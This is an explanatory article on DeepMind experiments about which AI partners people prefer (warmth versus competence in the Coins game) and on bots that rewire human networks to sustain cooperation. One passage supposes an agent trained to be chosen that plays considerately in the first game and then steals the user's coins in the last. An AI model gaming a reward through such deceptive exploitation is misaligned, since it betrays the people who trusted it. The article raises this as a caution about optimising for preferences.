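# Google DeepMind's experiments on human–AI cooperation: warmth, competence and an AI that rewires groups

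## Social dilemmas and how people judge a partner

Human–AI cooperation is a field of AI research about situations in which people and AI systems affect each other's results. Two recurring questions are which AI partners people want when they can choose among several, and whether an AI can help people cooperate with each other without being a partner to any of them. Between 2022 and 2024, Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published experiments on both questions with two sets of co-authors.

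In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play a coin-collecting game with trained programs and asked which programs they liked. Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske are psychologists who were then both at Princeton University. The three posted a preprint in January 2022, presented the paper that May at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and later published an extended journal version under the same title (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024). In August 2023 they also published *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023), which reports nine studies of how people see AI systems such as virtual assistants and chess programs. A month later, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) turned to cooperation among people in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. That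 team of seven, all at Google DeepMind, trained a program to recommend who in a group should have links with whom.

### The dilemma in numbers

All the games in this work are social dilemmas, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The smallest example is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player can cooperate, paying 50 points so that the other receives 100, or defect, paying nothing and giving nothing. These payoffs come from an experiment that Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) analysed in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*.

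| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you +50, other +50 | you −50, other +100 |
| **You defect** | you +100, other −50 | you 0, other 0 |

You earn 50 more points by defecting, whatever the other player does. If they cooperate, you get 100 instead of 50, and if they defect, you get 0 instead of −50. But two players who both reason this way earn nothing, when they could have earned 50 each by cooperating.

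The same payoffs apply in a group where each person is linked to several others, called neighbours. Suppose you have *k* neighbours and *m* of them cooperate. You receive 100*m* points whatever you do, and you lose 50*k* if you cooperate. Defecting therefore always leaves you with 50*k* more points than cooperating would, although you would still gain 50*k* overall if everyone cooperated. In the experiment, each player made one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours. A player who wanted to stop giving to one defector also had to stop giving to every cooperator, which considerably affects what happens to groups over time.

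### Reinforcement learning

The DeepMind programs, which researchers call agents, learned to play through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to gain more reward. At each step the agent receives a description of the state of the game, and a rule called its policy assigns a probability to every available action. The policy starts out random. The agent acts, the game returns a reward, and the training algorithm gradually adjusts the policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

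Both sets of experiments used an algorithm called advantage actor–critic, which judges whether an action turned out "better than expected" against an estimate of the reward still to come. The agent learns this estimate alongside its policy. The gap between the estimate and what the agent then earns determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the action just taken. In "deep" reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers computes both the policy and the estimate. Training takes far more games than human groups could play in a reasonable time, so the agents practised in simulation before meeting real people.

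Designers choose what an agent's reward counts. If it counts only the agent's own points, nothing in training discourages the agent from taking them at someone else's expense. McKee, Bai and Fiske produced selfish and considerate versions of the same agent by varying how much weight it gave to the other player's reward.

### Warmth and competence

Someone playing a social dilemma with a stranger wants to know whether the stranger will take advantage of them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people make this judgement about each other. In their 2007 review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argued that people judge others on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is about intent and includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Competence is about ability and includes intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy.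 People judge warmth to work out whether the other's interests fit their own, and competence to work out whether the other can act on its intentions.

Fiske and colleagues also held that warmth is the primary dimension because people judge it sooner and give it more weight. The evidence that people give it more weight is moderate. In one study they review, of 200 words for character traits, warmth and competence together accounted for 97% of the variation in how favourably people rated the traits overall, with weights of 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence. The evidence that people judge warmth sooner includes an experiment in which people saw a face for a tenth of a second. Of all the traits they judged, their ratings of trustworthiness most closely matched the ratings people gave without a time limit, followed by their ratings of competence.

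According to Fiske and colleagues, warmth weighs more because kindness and honesty help the people around the person who has them, while skill mainly helps its owner. An observer therefore has more at stake in another person's warmth. It also follows that competence is not always welcome, since a capable enemy can do more damage than a clumsy one. In a game where a partner can take your points, a competent partner may be one who is good at taking them, so the simple prediction that people like competent partners is doubtful.

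The theory comes from research on stereotypes. Fiske and her collaborators asked people how their society sees various groups, and found that many groups are rated high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. American respondents rated older people as warm but not competent, and reported pity. They rated rich people as competent but cold, and reported envy. Homeless people were rated low on both and drew contempt. The researchers found similar patterns in all 19 countries they had studied by then.

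This research is useful for experiments with AI because it explains where ratings of warmth and competence come from. People saw groups that compete with their own as less warm (an average correlation of −0.52 across groups, and −0.27 across individual respondents). They saw high-status groups as more competent, with a correlation across groups of 0.94, so high that the two measures were practically the same thing. Competition predicts perceived warmth only fairly loosely, but experimental evidence also supports the link. People randomly assigned to compete came to dislike each other, and those assigned to cooperate came to like each other. A social dilemma lets an experimenter vary competition directly, because a program's interests in effect fit a player's if it leaves the player's points alone and conflict with them if it takes those points.

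### What people say and what they choose

Most research on AI partners had measured performance. Studies that trained agents to work with people reported the score, accuracy or win rate, as McKee and colleagues point out in the journal version of their paper. These measures are convenient because the game produces them automatically, and the score is often what the agent has learned to maximise. In Fiske's terms, they all measure competence. They can miss people's preferences, since two agents may bring a team about the same score while the people on the team strongly prefer one of them.

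There are two ways to find out which partners people prefer. One is to ask them, which gives a stated preference. In McKee and colleagues' version, participants who had just played with two agents marked on a five-point scale whether they preferred "co-player A" or "co-player B". Questions like this are easy to ask and give graded answers, but the answers have no consequences for the participants. Participants may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants, a problem known as experimenter demand.

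To observe people's revealed preferences, meaning the preferences their choices show, McKee and colleagues borrowed partner choice from evolutionary biology and behavioural economics. After one game with an agent, the participant could play the next one with the same agent or alone. Participants earned money according to their points, so a choice made to please the experimenter could lower their earnings. This weakens experimenter demand but does not remove it. They also see partner choice as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI product, as when a commuter decides after a few rides whether to keep using a self-driving car.

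Someone who chooses to leave a partner may dislike the partner or may simply expect to earn more alone, and the choice itself does not show which. The analysis therefore has to test whether perceived warmth still predicts the choice after controlling for the participant's score.

### Why cooperation decays in groups

In larger groups, cooperation usually starts high and then falls. McKee and colleagues studied groups of 16, in which about 70% of players cooperated in the first round, on average across all conditions. In groups where the links between players never changed, the rate had fallen to 42.8% by round 15.

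*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, lists several possible reasons why a fixed network does not sustain cooperation. One is that many people cooperate only as long as enough of those around them do. Another is that players learn from others that free-riding is profitable. The rule that each player makes one choice for all neighbours makes things worse, because a conditional cooperator who loses patience with one defector stops cooperating with everybody. Her cooperative neighbours then see her defect, and some of them stop cooperating too.

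People outside the laboratory can often respond more precisely, by cutting ties with the defector. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested what happens when players have that option. Groups averaging 20 people, recruited online, played with the payoffs given above, and the game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. In one condition, the links between players stayed fixed, and in another, the experimenters reshuffled them at random every round. In the remaining two, the software picked either 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and could then form a link with that person or break an existing one.

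Cooperation fell in the fixed networks, the reshuffled networks and those that updated 10% of pairs, but held steady in those that updated 30%. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so players who cooperated ended up with more neighbours who also cooperated.

Speed may have made the difference because it gave cooperators more chances to drop defectors. At the 30% rate, a cooperator has a 15% chance per round of being able to drop a particular defecting neighbour, because the software has to pick the pair and then pick the cooperator to decide. At the 10% rate, the chance is 5%. An average game lasted five rounds, with four updates between them, which brings the chance over the whole game to about 48% in the fast condition and 19% in the slow one. A defector in a slow network could therefore expect to keep most of his cooperative neighbours until the end.

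Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that in fixed networks both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours. In the fast-changing networks selfishness still spread, but players were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours were doing. The researchers suspect that these players were trying to attract new partners. The difference between the networks is not clear-cut, because across all rounds defectors in every condition switched more often when more of their neighbours cooperated.

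### Bots that offer to change links

Fast updating keeps cooperation from falling. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested whether simple bots could raise it. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of a similar game, in which cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. In every round, 5% of pairs could change their link. In most conditions, 16 bots joined the group, each linked to one person.

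Some bots only played the game, either always cooperating or copying their neighbour's last move. Neither kind stopped the decline in cooperation. Other bots always cooperated and offered their neighbour an extra chance to make or break a link with another human player, and the neighbour could refuse the offer. These bots differed only in the offers they made.

| Offers from the bots | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
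|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a link with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a link with a cooperator ("engaged") | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a link with a defector ("disengaged") | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The three kinds of offer added the same number of chances to change links, so the final differences come from who got connected to whom. Each row averages only eight groups, and the disengaged condition started lowest, so it had the most room to rise. Still, a gap of nearly 50 points between the last two rows is hard to attribute to chance. The effect of the disengaged bots also persisted when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

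Shirado and Christakis attribute the result to exclusion, which they call "decentralized ostracism". Like Rand and colleagues, they rely on assortative mixing, in which cooperators link mainly with cooperators and defectors with defectors. This is supposed to protect cooperators from defectors' bad example and the losses they cause, and to give defectors a reason to change, because they lose the partners they were exploiting. In the 2020 experiment, cooperators clustered together only in the disengaged condition, which was also the only one where they came to earn more than defectors.

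That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Shirado and Christakis varied the offers, and clustering was one of the results. The random offers are hard to explain with this theory, because they held cooperation at 68% even though cooperators didn't cluster and had no earnings advantage. Clustering may lift cooperation above its starting level, but a group can evidently avoid the decline without it.

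In a further experiment in the same paper, a single bot with five links raised cooperation in groups of 16 by adapting its offers. If a cooperating neighbour had links to defectors, the bot suggested cutting one of them. If all of that neighbour's contacts cooperated, it suggested adding another cooperator. By the later rounds, more than half of its interventions were offers of new links. Such offers had done badly when bots made them to everyone from the start, but this bot made them to cooperators. In 2020, offering new links to defectors still looked like a mistake, but the planner that McKee and colleagues trained three years later raised cooperation while recommending many such links in the early rounds.

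## The Coins experiments: which AI partners people prefer

McKee and colleagues began with pairs of players rather than groups. They used Coins, a simple video game in which two players walk around a small room and pick up coins. They needed a game in which a partner could be considerate or selfish and also skilled or clumsy. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't involve skill, because players only choose between two buttons.

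### The rules of Coins

Each player has a colour, and every coin matches one of the two players. You pick up a coin by stepping onto it. You earn the same for either colour, but the colour affects the other player's score. Study 1 used the game's original payoffs, and Studies 2 and 3 added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points.

| Coin you pick up | You, Study 1 | Other player, Study 1 | You, Studies 2 and 3 | Other player, Studies 2 and 3 |
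|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| The other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Participants played in a room of 11 by 11 cells. A game lasted 300 steps, or one minute, and at each step every cell had a 0.0005 chance of producing a coin. On average, that makes about 18 coins per game (121 × 0.0005 × 300), nine of each colour.

Suppose the players pick up all 18 coins. Under the original payoffs, two players who take only their own colour earn 9 points each. If they ignore colour and share the coins evenly, each still gains 9 points. But each also loses 2 points for every coin of their colour that the other takes, which happens about 4.5 times, so both end up with 0. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library that includes Coins, gives the same expected score for players who ignore colour. If only one player takes the other's colour, collecting all nine of their own coins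 and half of the other's, that player earns 13.5 points and the other gets 4.5 − 9 = −4.5. These four results rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes Coins a social dilemma.

With the higher payoffs, two considerate players earn 45 each and two who ignore colour earn 36. McKee and colleagues say the dilemma stays the same because every reward rises by the same amount. This is true of any coin that somebody would pick up anyway, since stealing it still gains the thief 1 point and costs the owner 3. But if the owner would never have reached the coin, stealing it costs them 2 points under the original payoffs and nothing under the new ones, so stealing does slightly less harm in Studies 2 and 3.

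### Four agents

To train a selfish agent and a prosocial one, the researchers used Social Value Orientation (SVO), an angle θ that sets how the agent weighs the other player's reward against its own. McKee and colleagues give this formula for the quantity that the agent learns to maximise:

U = (own reward) × cos θ + (other player's reward) × sin θ

At 0°, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the agent's own points count and a stolen coin is worth +1. At 45°, both are about 0.71, so a coin of the agent's own colour is worth 0.71 and a stolen coin is worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71. Under the original payoffs, stealing is a loss at any angle above about 27°.

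The first SVO agents used a different reward formula. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent its own points minus a penalty for any gap between the actual division of rewards and the division it was meant to prefer. A 45° agent aims for equal shares under that formula, whereas in the Coins experiments it aims for the highest total, regardless of who gets the points.

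Each agent trained for 50 million steps in self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. The selfish agents soon learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their combined score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and picked up fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the other player's, and their scores rose substantially.

The selfish result was no surprise, because Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had trained 100 pairs of agents on a version of Coins, and their selfish agents also ended up taking coins of every colour. But Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate if they train with a varied set of partners. Playing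 only against copies of themselves may therefore partly explain why DeepMind's selfish agents stole.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also found that an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. Against a thief, it scored 58 points less than a second thief would have. DeepMind's prosocial agents probably had the same weakness, because their training partners had no reason to steal and the agents had no reason to learn to retaliate.

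To vary skill, the researchers made a second version of each agent, replacing its chosen move with a random one half the time on average. They call these agents "trembling" and the unaltered ones "steady". The random moves applied only after training, so a trembling agent had learned the same policy as the steady version but carried it out badly. A trembling prosocial agent sometimes picked up the wrong coins by accident, and a trembling selfish agent collected fewer coins of every kind.

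### Three studies

The researchers recruited all their participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Participants first practised alone. During the games, the screen showed the last three coins anyone had picked up, but no running score.

In Study 1, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, in six pairs that covered every possible comparison between the four agents. After each game, they rated their partner on five-point scales for how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings to measure perceived warmth and the last two to measure perceived competence. After each pair of games, participants marked which of the two partners they preferred. They received $2.50 plus a bonus of 10 cents per point, and the bonus averaged $7.43.

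Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and the higher payoffs, at 2 cents per point. The researchers changed the payoffs because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, which could distort a decision about whether to stay with a partner. They made this change one study before introducing the new way of measuring preferences, to keep the effects of the two changes separate.

Study 3 introduced that new measure, with 301 people. Each participant played one game with a single randomly selected agent and rated it. They then learned that there would be one more game, which they could play with the same partner or alone. Because each person had only one partner, earlier partners could not influence the decision, and participants had less time to get tired. They received $1.25 plus an average bonus of $1.25.

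People perceived the agents as the researchers had intended. They rated prosocial agents as warmer than selfish ones by 1.77 points in Study 1, 1.69 in Study 2 and 1.35 in Study 3. They rated steady agents as more competent than trembling ones by 0.53, 0.54 and 0.80 points. The agents differed more in perceived warmth than in competence, which made warmth more likely to explain people's preferences.

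### Warmth predicts preferences better than the score does

The researchers report the link between ratings and preferences as odds ratios. In Study 1, each point by which a participant rated one partner warmer than the other multiplied the odds in favour of the warmer one by 2.23. If the participant was otherwise indifferent, a one-point difference moves the predicted preference from 50% to 69% of the way towards the warmer partner. The odds ratio for warmth was 2.63 in Study 2 and 2.10 in Study 3, where it applies to the decision to stay with a partner.

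People tended to prefer the partner who seemed less competent in Study 1 (odds ratio 0.78) and Study 2 (odds ratio 0.81). In Study 3, competence had no significant relationship with the choice.

The researchers then compared three ways of predicting preferences: from the participant's two ratings, from the points the participant had scored, or from which agents the participant had met. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a model's errors with a penalty for each quantity it estimates, and R², which is roughly the share of the variation in preferences that the model accounts for. A lower AIC or a higher R² is better. Both allow comparisons within a study, but the columns below are not comparable with each other because AIC depends on the data set and Study 3 used a different kind of R².

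| Prediction from | Study 1: AIC (R²) | Study 2: AIC (R²) | Study 3: AIC (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth and competence | 1611.2 (0.436) | 1510.4 (0.496) | 356.2 (0.242) |
| Participant's score | 1697.2 (0.363) | 2049.4 (0.214) | 390.5 (0.101) |
| Which agents they met | 1661.9 (0.362) | 1608.7 (0.403) | 372.5 (0.188) |

The ratings gave the best predictions every time. They did better even than the agents' identities, although the agents' behaviour is what the experimenters controlled. Two people can have quite different games with the same agent, depending on where the coins appear and how they play, and their ratings reflect some of these differences.

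The comparison with the score is somewhat unfair because participants saw no running total. They could only guess how many points they had earned with each partner, but they could watch the partner take their coins. The score was also a worse record of the partner's behavior in Study 2, where the higher payoffs added 2 points to a participant's score whenever either player picked up a coin. A partner who took many of the participant's coins therefore raised the score as well as lowering it. This may be why R² for the score fell from 0.363 to 0.214.

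Warmth still predicted people's preferences when the researchers put ratings and score into the same model. To compare them on one scale, they calculated odds ratios per standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The odds ratios for warmth were 3.02, 5.56 and 2.27 in the three studies, compared with 2.13, 1.50 and 1.47 for the score. The score also mattered, and in Study 1 it was not far behind warmth. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different game, where productivity only weakly predicted which AI partners people preferred.

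McKee and colleagues also note that people's stated preferences closely matched their choices, and conclude that stated preferences are a cheap and useful addition to this kind of research. But each study used different people, and nobody both marked a preference on a scale and made a choice with money at stake. The agreement is therefore between groups, and the studies cannot show how often an individual's choice differs from their stated preference.

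### Why competence counted against a partner

McKee and colleagues expected people to prefer partners who seemed both warm and competent. They were surprised that people preferred less competent partners, and they offer several possible explanations.

People may have treated selfishness as a skill. The tutorial or the instructions might have made Coins look like a competition, in which a player who grabs every coin is playing well. Consistent with this, people rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones, by 0.32 points in Study 1 and 0.26 in Study 2, although both had trained for the same length of time. A high competence rating was therefore partly a sign that the partner had been stealing. In Study 3, the difference in competence ratings fell just short of significance, and competence no longer counted against a partner.

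The effect may also come from the choice of agents. In all three studies, people preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady selfish one, which makes sense because the trembling agent takes fewer of their coins. The steady selfish agent corresponds to the capable enemy in Fiske's theory. By the same logic, people should prefer a competent prosocial partner, which can reliably leave their coins alone. The regressions can't test this, because they estimate a single effect of competence across all four agents. Because two of the four agents were selfish, an average effect slightly below zero is not so strange, and a different mix might have produced a positive one.

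McKee and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may arise because people give warmth priority over competence when they judge each other. That could explain why competence mattered little, but not why it counted against a partner.

Participants' written descriptions of their partners are also evidence against a general dislike of competence. The researchers used a program to score how positive these descriptions were. In every study, participants wrote more positively about partners who seemed warmer. In Studies 2 and 3, they also wrote more positively about partners who seemed more competent, though this link was only about a third as strong.

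The journal version lists its first hypothesis, that people would prefer agents they saw as "warm and competent", as supported, but only the half about warmth held. People preferred agents they saw as warmer in all three studies. In two of the studies they preferred agents they saw as less competent, and in the third, perceived competence had no clear effect. The data do support the looser claim that ratings of warmth and competence together help predict preferences.

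The journal version also corrects a mistake about Study 3, reporting that competence did not significantly predict partner choice after controlling for the score. The main text of the conference paper said that both warmth and competence still predicted it, but the appendix gave a p-value of 0.44 for competence, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong 44% of the time.

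### Does warmth cause the preference?

The experiments show that an agent's behaviour affects how much people want to play with it. The researchers assigned agents at random in Study 3 and randomised their order in the other two, so differences between the participants cannot explain why prosocial agents were more popular.

The evidence about perceived warmth is weaker because the researchers measured it without varying it separately from behaviour. Participants rated their partners after playing, so someone who had just lost several coins to a partner may have rated it as cold and also decided to leave, without the perceived coldness causing the decision. Controlling for the score only partly solves this, since the same score can come from a quiet game with few coins or a busy one with a lot of stealing. A person may also decide that they like a partner and then rate it as warm. To separate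 these possibilities, an experimenter would have to keep the agent's play the same and change only how warm it seems, for example by describing it differently.

Even if warmth does cause the choice, people may be thinking about money. Rating a partner as "well-intentioned" in Coins is close to predicting that it will leave your coins alone in the next game. One game's score depends a lot on luck, so this rating could well predict future earnings better than the score does. People who choose warm partners would then be looking after their own interests, which is the purpose of warmth judgements in Fiske's theory.

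Some people may also have left because they expected to earn more alone. If a solo player earned the same 3 points per coin, someone fast enough to collect all 18 coins would earn 54 points, compared with 45 alongside a perfectly considerate partner. Someone who could collect only 12 would earn 36 alone and do better with the partner.

### Guilt, anger and preferences as a training target

Participants wrote about their partners as if more than money mattered. Prosocial agents often made them feel guilty. One participant found an agent "too nice" and tried not to take many of its points. Another admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and felt bad about it. Selfish agents made people angry. One person wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards an agent and wanting to erase it, because both could have gained by collecting their own colours.

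McKee and colleagues present these comments as anecdotes, which can't show how common such feelings were. They contrast the comments with earlier research by Karpus and colleagues, who concluded that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. The comments and that conclusion are compatible to some extent, because the participant who felt bad about stealing still stole.

McKee and colleagues suggest that if people's preferences carry information that the score misses, developers could train agents to satisfy them. They compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, in which a language model learns to produce answers that a simulation of human preferences scores highly. But they warn against relying on this approach. Citing Charles Goodhart and Marilyn Strathern, they note that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people optimise for it, and that satisfying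 preferences would not by itself align an AI system with human values.

Study 3 suggests how this could go wrong. After the first game, participants chose whether to keep their partner for the second and final game. An agent trained in this set-up and rewarded both for being chosen and for its own points would do best by leaving people's coins alone in the first game and stealing them in the second.

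## Whether warmth matters with other tasks and other AI systems

In Coins, people could judge an agent only by watching it play. People get to know most AI systems by using them, reading about them or hearing what the maker says they are for. In their nine 2023 studies, McKee and colleagues asked 3,300 people recruited online about a much wider range of systems, including virtual assistants, film recommenders, game-playing programs and tools for hiring and health care.

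### What makes an AI seem warm or competent

Three studies of 30 people each tested whether people treat AI systems as more than tools. Participants attributed more intentions and goals to AI systems than to ordinary tools with similar uses. They also expected to be more polite to the AI systems, but not to feel more grateful to them.

In the next two studies, participants wrote down their impressions of AI systems, and a program counted the words related to warmth and competence. About 9% of the content concerned warmth and about 11% competence. People's impressions of human groups usually contain more about warmth than competence, so McKee and colleagues suggest that competence may be the more prominent trait in impressions of AI. But the trait people mention most is not necessarily the one that most affects whether they cooperate.

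In the sixth study, 154 people rated 15 AI systems on five-point scales. Each extra point of perceived shared interests went with 0.42 points more perceived warmth. Each extra point of perceived autonomy, or how independent a system seemed, went with 0.25 points more perceived competence. The figure for status was only 0.11, although status tracks perceived competence almost perfectly across human groups. A correction published in September 2023 fixed a wrong label in the caption for the chart of these ratings and did not change the paper's conclusions.

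These are correlations, so the researchers followed them with two experiments on a fictitious AI called Rho. In Study 7, 901 people read a short description of it. Some read, for example, that its designers had made it "find it rewarding to help a partner win games", and others that it found it rewarding to beat its opponents. People who read about a reward for helping saw slightly more shared interests with Rho (3.31 against 3.15 on a five-point scale). People who saw more shared interests also tended to see Rho as warmer. McKee and colleagues estimate that the description raised perceived warmth by 0.09 points through its effect on perceived shared interests (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.18).

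Study 8 varied whether Rho could act without a prompt from a person, which had a clearer effect. The 903 participants rated the self-starting version 3.42 for autonomy and the other version 2.80. The estimated effect on perceived competence, through autonomy, was 0.23 points. Both estimates assume that nothing else shaping people's impressions raised the two ratings together. That could have happened, because the researchers varied the descriptions but only measured perceived interests and autonomy.

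### Does perceived warmth change what people do?

Study 9 put money at stake. Each of 1,040 participants played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with an AI, in which players choose how much to cooperate. Both players start a round with 10 tokens and can send any number of them to the other player, who receives five times as many. A player's reward is

rᵢ = e − cᵢ + 5c₋ᵢ

where e is the 10 starting tokens, cᵢ is the number the player sends and c₋ᵢ is the number the other player sends. Two players who send everything earn 50 each, and two who send nothing earn 10 each. A player who keeps everything while the other sends everything earns 60 and leaves the other with nothing.

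The researchers trained three agents with different SVO angles to share little, a moderate amount or a lot, and told participants what kind of reward their agent pursued. They also varied autonomy by having some agents start choosing by themselves and others wait for the participant to click a button. Participants first rated their agent after sending their own tokens but before seeing how many it had sent. They knew little about the agent then except its description, but already rated the most aligned agent 3.08 for warmth and the least aligned one 2.26. After two rounds of play, the assigned agent accounted for about 31% of the variation in warmth ratings, up from 9%. The agent's play therefore seems to have affected these ratings a good deal more than the description did.

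People also sent more tokens to agents they rated as warmer. In the first round, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of sending a token rather than keeping it by 1.16, so someone who would otherwise send 5 tokens would send about 5.4. In the second round, the odds ratio was 1.39, which would raise 5 tokens to about 5.8. Perceived competence had no clear link with the first transfer (odds ratio 1.02) and a small one with the second (1.13).

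People rated the agent after making each choice, so, as in Coins, they may have rated a partner as warm because they liked it, rather than liked it because it seemed warm. McKee and colleagues also compared transfers with ratings, not with the descriptions they had assigned, so Study 9 doesn't show whether a warmer description makes people more generous.

A later experiment makes that comparison. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) recruited 400 US residents, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, for one round of a trust game. Each participant could send up to 10 tokens to another player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the other player decided how much to return. Before playing, participants read a short description of the other player. It described the player as a human or an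 AI agent, as a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself, and as having a skill of 10/10 or 1/10.

People sent about the same amount to humans (6.31 tokens) and AI agents (6.32) when the description was warm. When it was cold, they sent 4.85 tokens to humans and 3.47 to AI agents. The drop was about twice as large for AI agents, although the test for this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04). High skill raised transfers from 4.89 to 5.56 tokens, with no significant difference between humans and AI. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth for AI agents, but found the opposite.

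Their experiment addresses a limitation of Coins, where the agents differed more in perceived warmth than in perceived competence. The descriptions moved ratings of competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale and ratings of warmth by only 1.9, yet warmth had about three times as much effect on transfers as competence did. Participants had not seen the other player do anything, so the effect must come from the description.

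As in Coins, people may still have favoured the warm player because they expected to earn more. The word "opponent" could also have discouraged them, whatever they thought of the player's motives.

### Tasks that need a capable partner

The trust game also requires very little competence, because returning tokens takes no skill. Teams with work to finish need more. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied how willing people are to accept an AI as a new teammate in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*. In one study, participants watched a video and imagined adding one of eight AI teammates to a team. In the other, laboratory teams worked with a "Wizard of Oz" teammate, a supposed AI that a person secretly controls.

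The researchers distinguish three kinds of openness to a newcomer: changing the team's routines, using the newcomer's knowledge, and accepting it socially as a valuable member. Perceived warmth and competence both affected how open people were, but competence was particularly important for using the AI's knowledge and for accepting it. The result for acceptance is surprising because acceptance includes liking and trust, and one might expect those to depend most on warmth.

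The difference from Coins probably arises because teammates share a goal, so people have less reason to worry about an AI teammate's intentions and more reason to worry about its mistakes. A direct test of this explanation would vary both the conflict of interest and the need for skill within one task, but no experiment described here does so.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

The participants in Coins never had the option of a human partner. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave people that choice in three studies with 975 participants, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025). Each mixed group had five human selectors and ten candidates, five of them people and five of them bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In each round, a selector with 10 points asked two candidates a question, read their answers, and then either invested in one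 of them or kept the points. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return.

The bots were much better partners than the humans. In the first study, they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises more closely. But selectors took advantage of this only under some conditions.

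| Were bots labelled? | Rounds | Selectors chose a bot | Selectors chose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (Study 1) | All | 41% | 45% |
| Yes (Study 2) | First two of 10 | 36% | 53% |
| Yes (Study 2) | Second half | 54% | 39% |
| No (Study 3) | Second half of 18 | 50% | 41% |

Without labels, selectors in Study 1 attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots, so they expected 5.4 points too few from bots and 1.4 too many from humans. They could have used message length to tell the two apart, because the bots' messages were about two and a half times as long as the humans'. Someone who always picked the candidate with the longer message would have chosen the more profitable one in about 76% of rounds. Selectors did so in 63% of rounds in the second half of the game.

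Labeling partners as human or bot at first made selectors less likely to choose bots, but later made them more likely to. In the opening rounds, selectors preferred humans, even though they didn't expect humans to return more. They switched to bots after seeing how each kind of partner behaved. Jiang and colleagues found the same reversal when they extended the game to 18 rounds. Bots also eventually overtook humans in the longer game without labels, but selectors in that version who gave up on human partners tended to keep their points instead of moving to bots.

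Human candidates did not become more generous in response to the competition. In the labelled groups of Study 2, they returned less, which made up for being chosen less often. Their earnings fell in the second half of the longer game.

Selectors didn't rate anyone's warmth, so the study doesn't show whether they came to like the bots or just noticed that the bots paid better. It does suggest that people can quickly get over a bad first impression of AI if the partner is reliable and they know which partner they are dealing with. It also suggests that they need this information to learn which partners are considerate. In Coins, people had it automatically because they played with a single partner and could see every coin that partner picked up.

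### Trusting an AI and repaying it

People may choose a considerate AI partner without treating it well. Researchers have often found that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, a pattern that *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the machine penalty. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that the penalty did not arise because people expected machines to be selfish.

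In their trust game, the first player could secure 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. In the other games below, both players chose at the same time. The second column shows how many points a player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

| Game | Gain from defecting | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
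|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | +30 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +30 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | +30 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | −50 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a human in every game. But they cooperated less with the AI than with a human in the three games where defecting against a cooperator earned more points than cooperating. In Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator would have lost them points, the difference was small and not significant. So people took advantage of the AI when they could profit from it, rather than simply trying to beat it.

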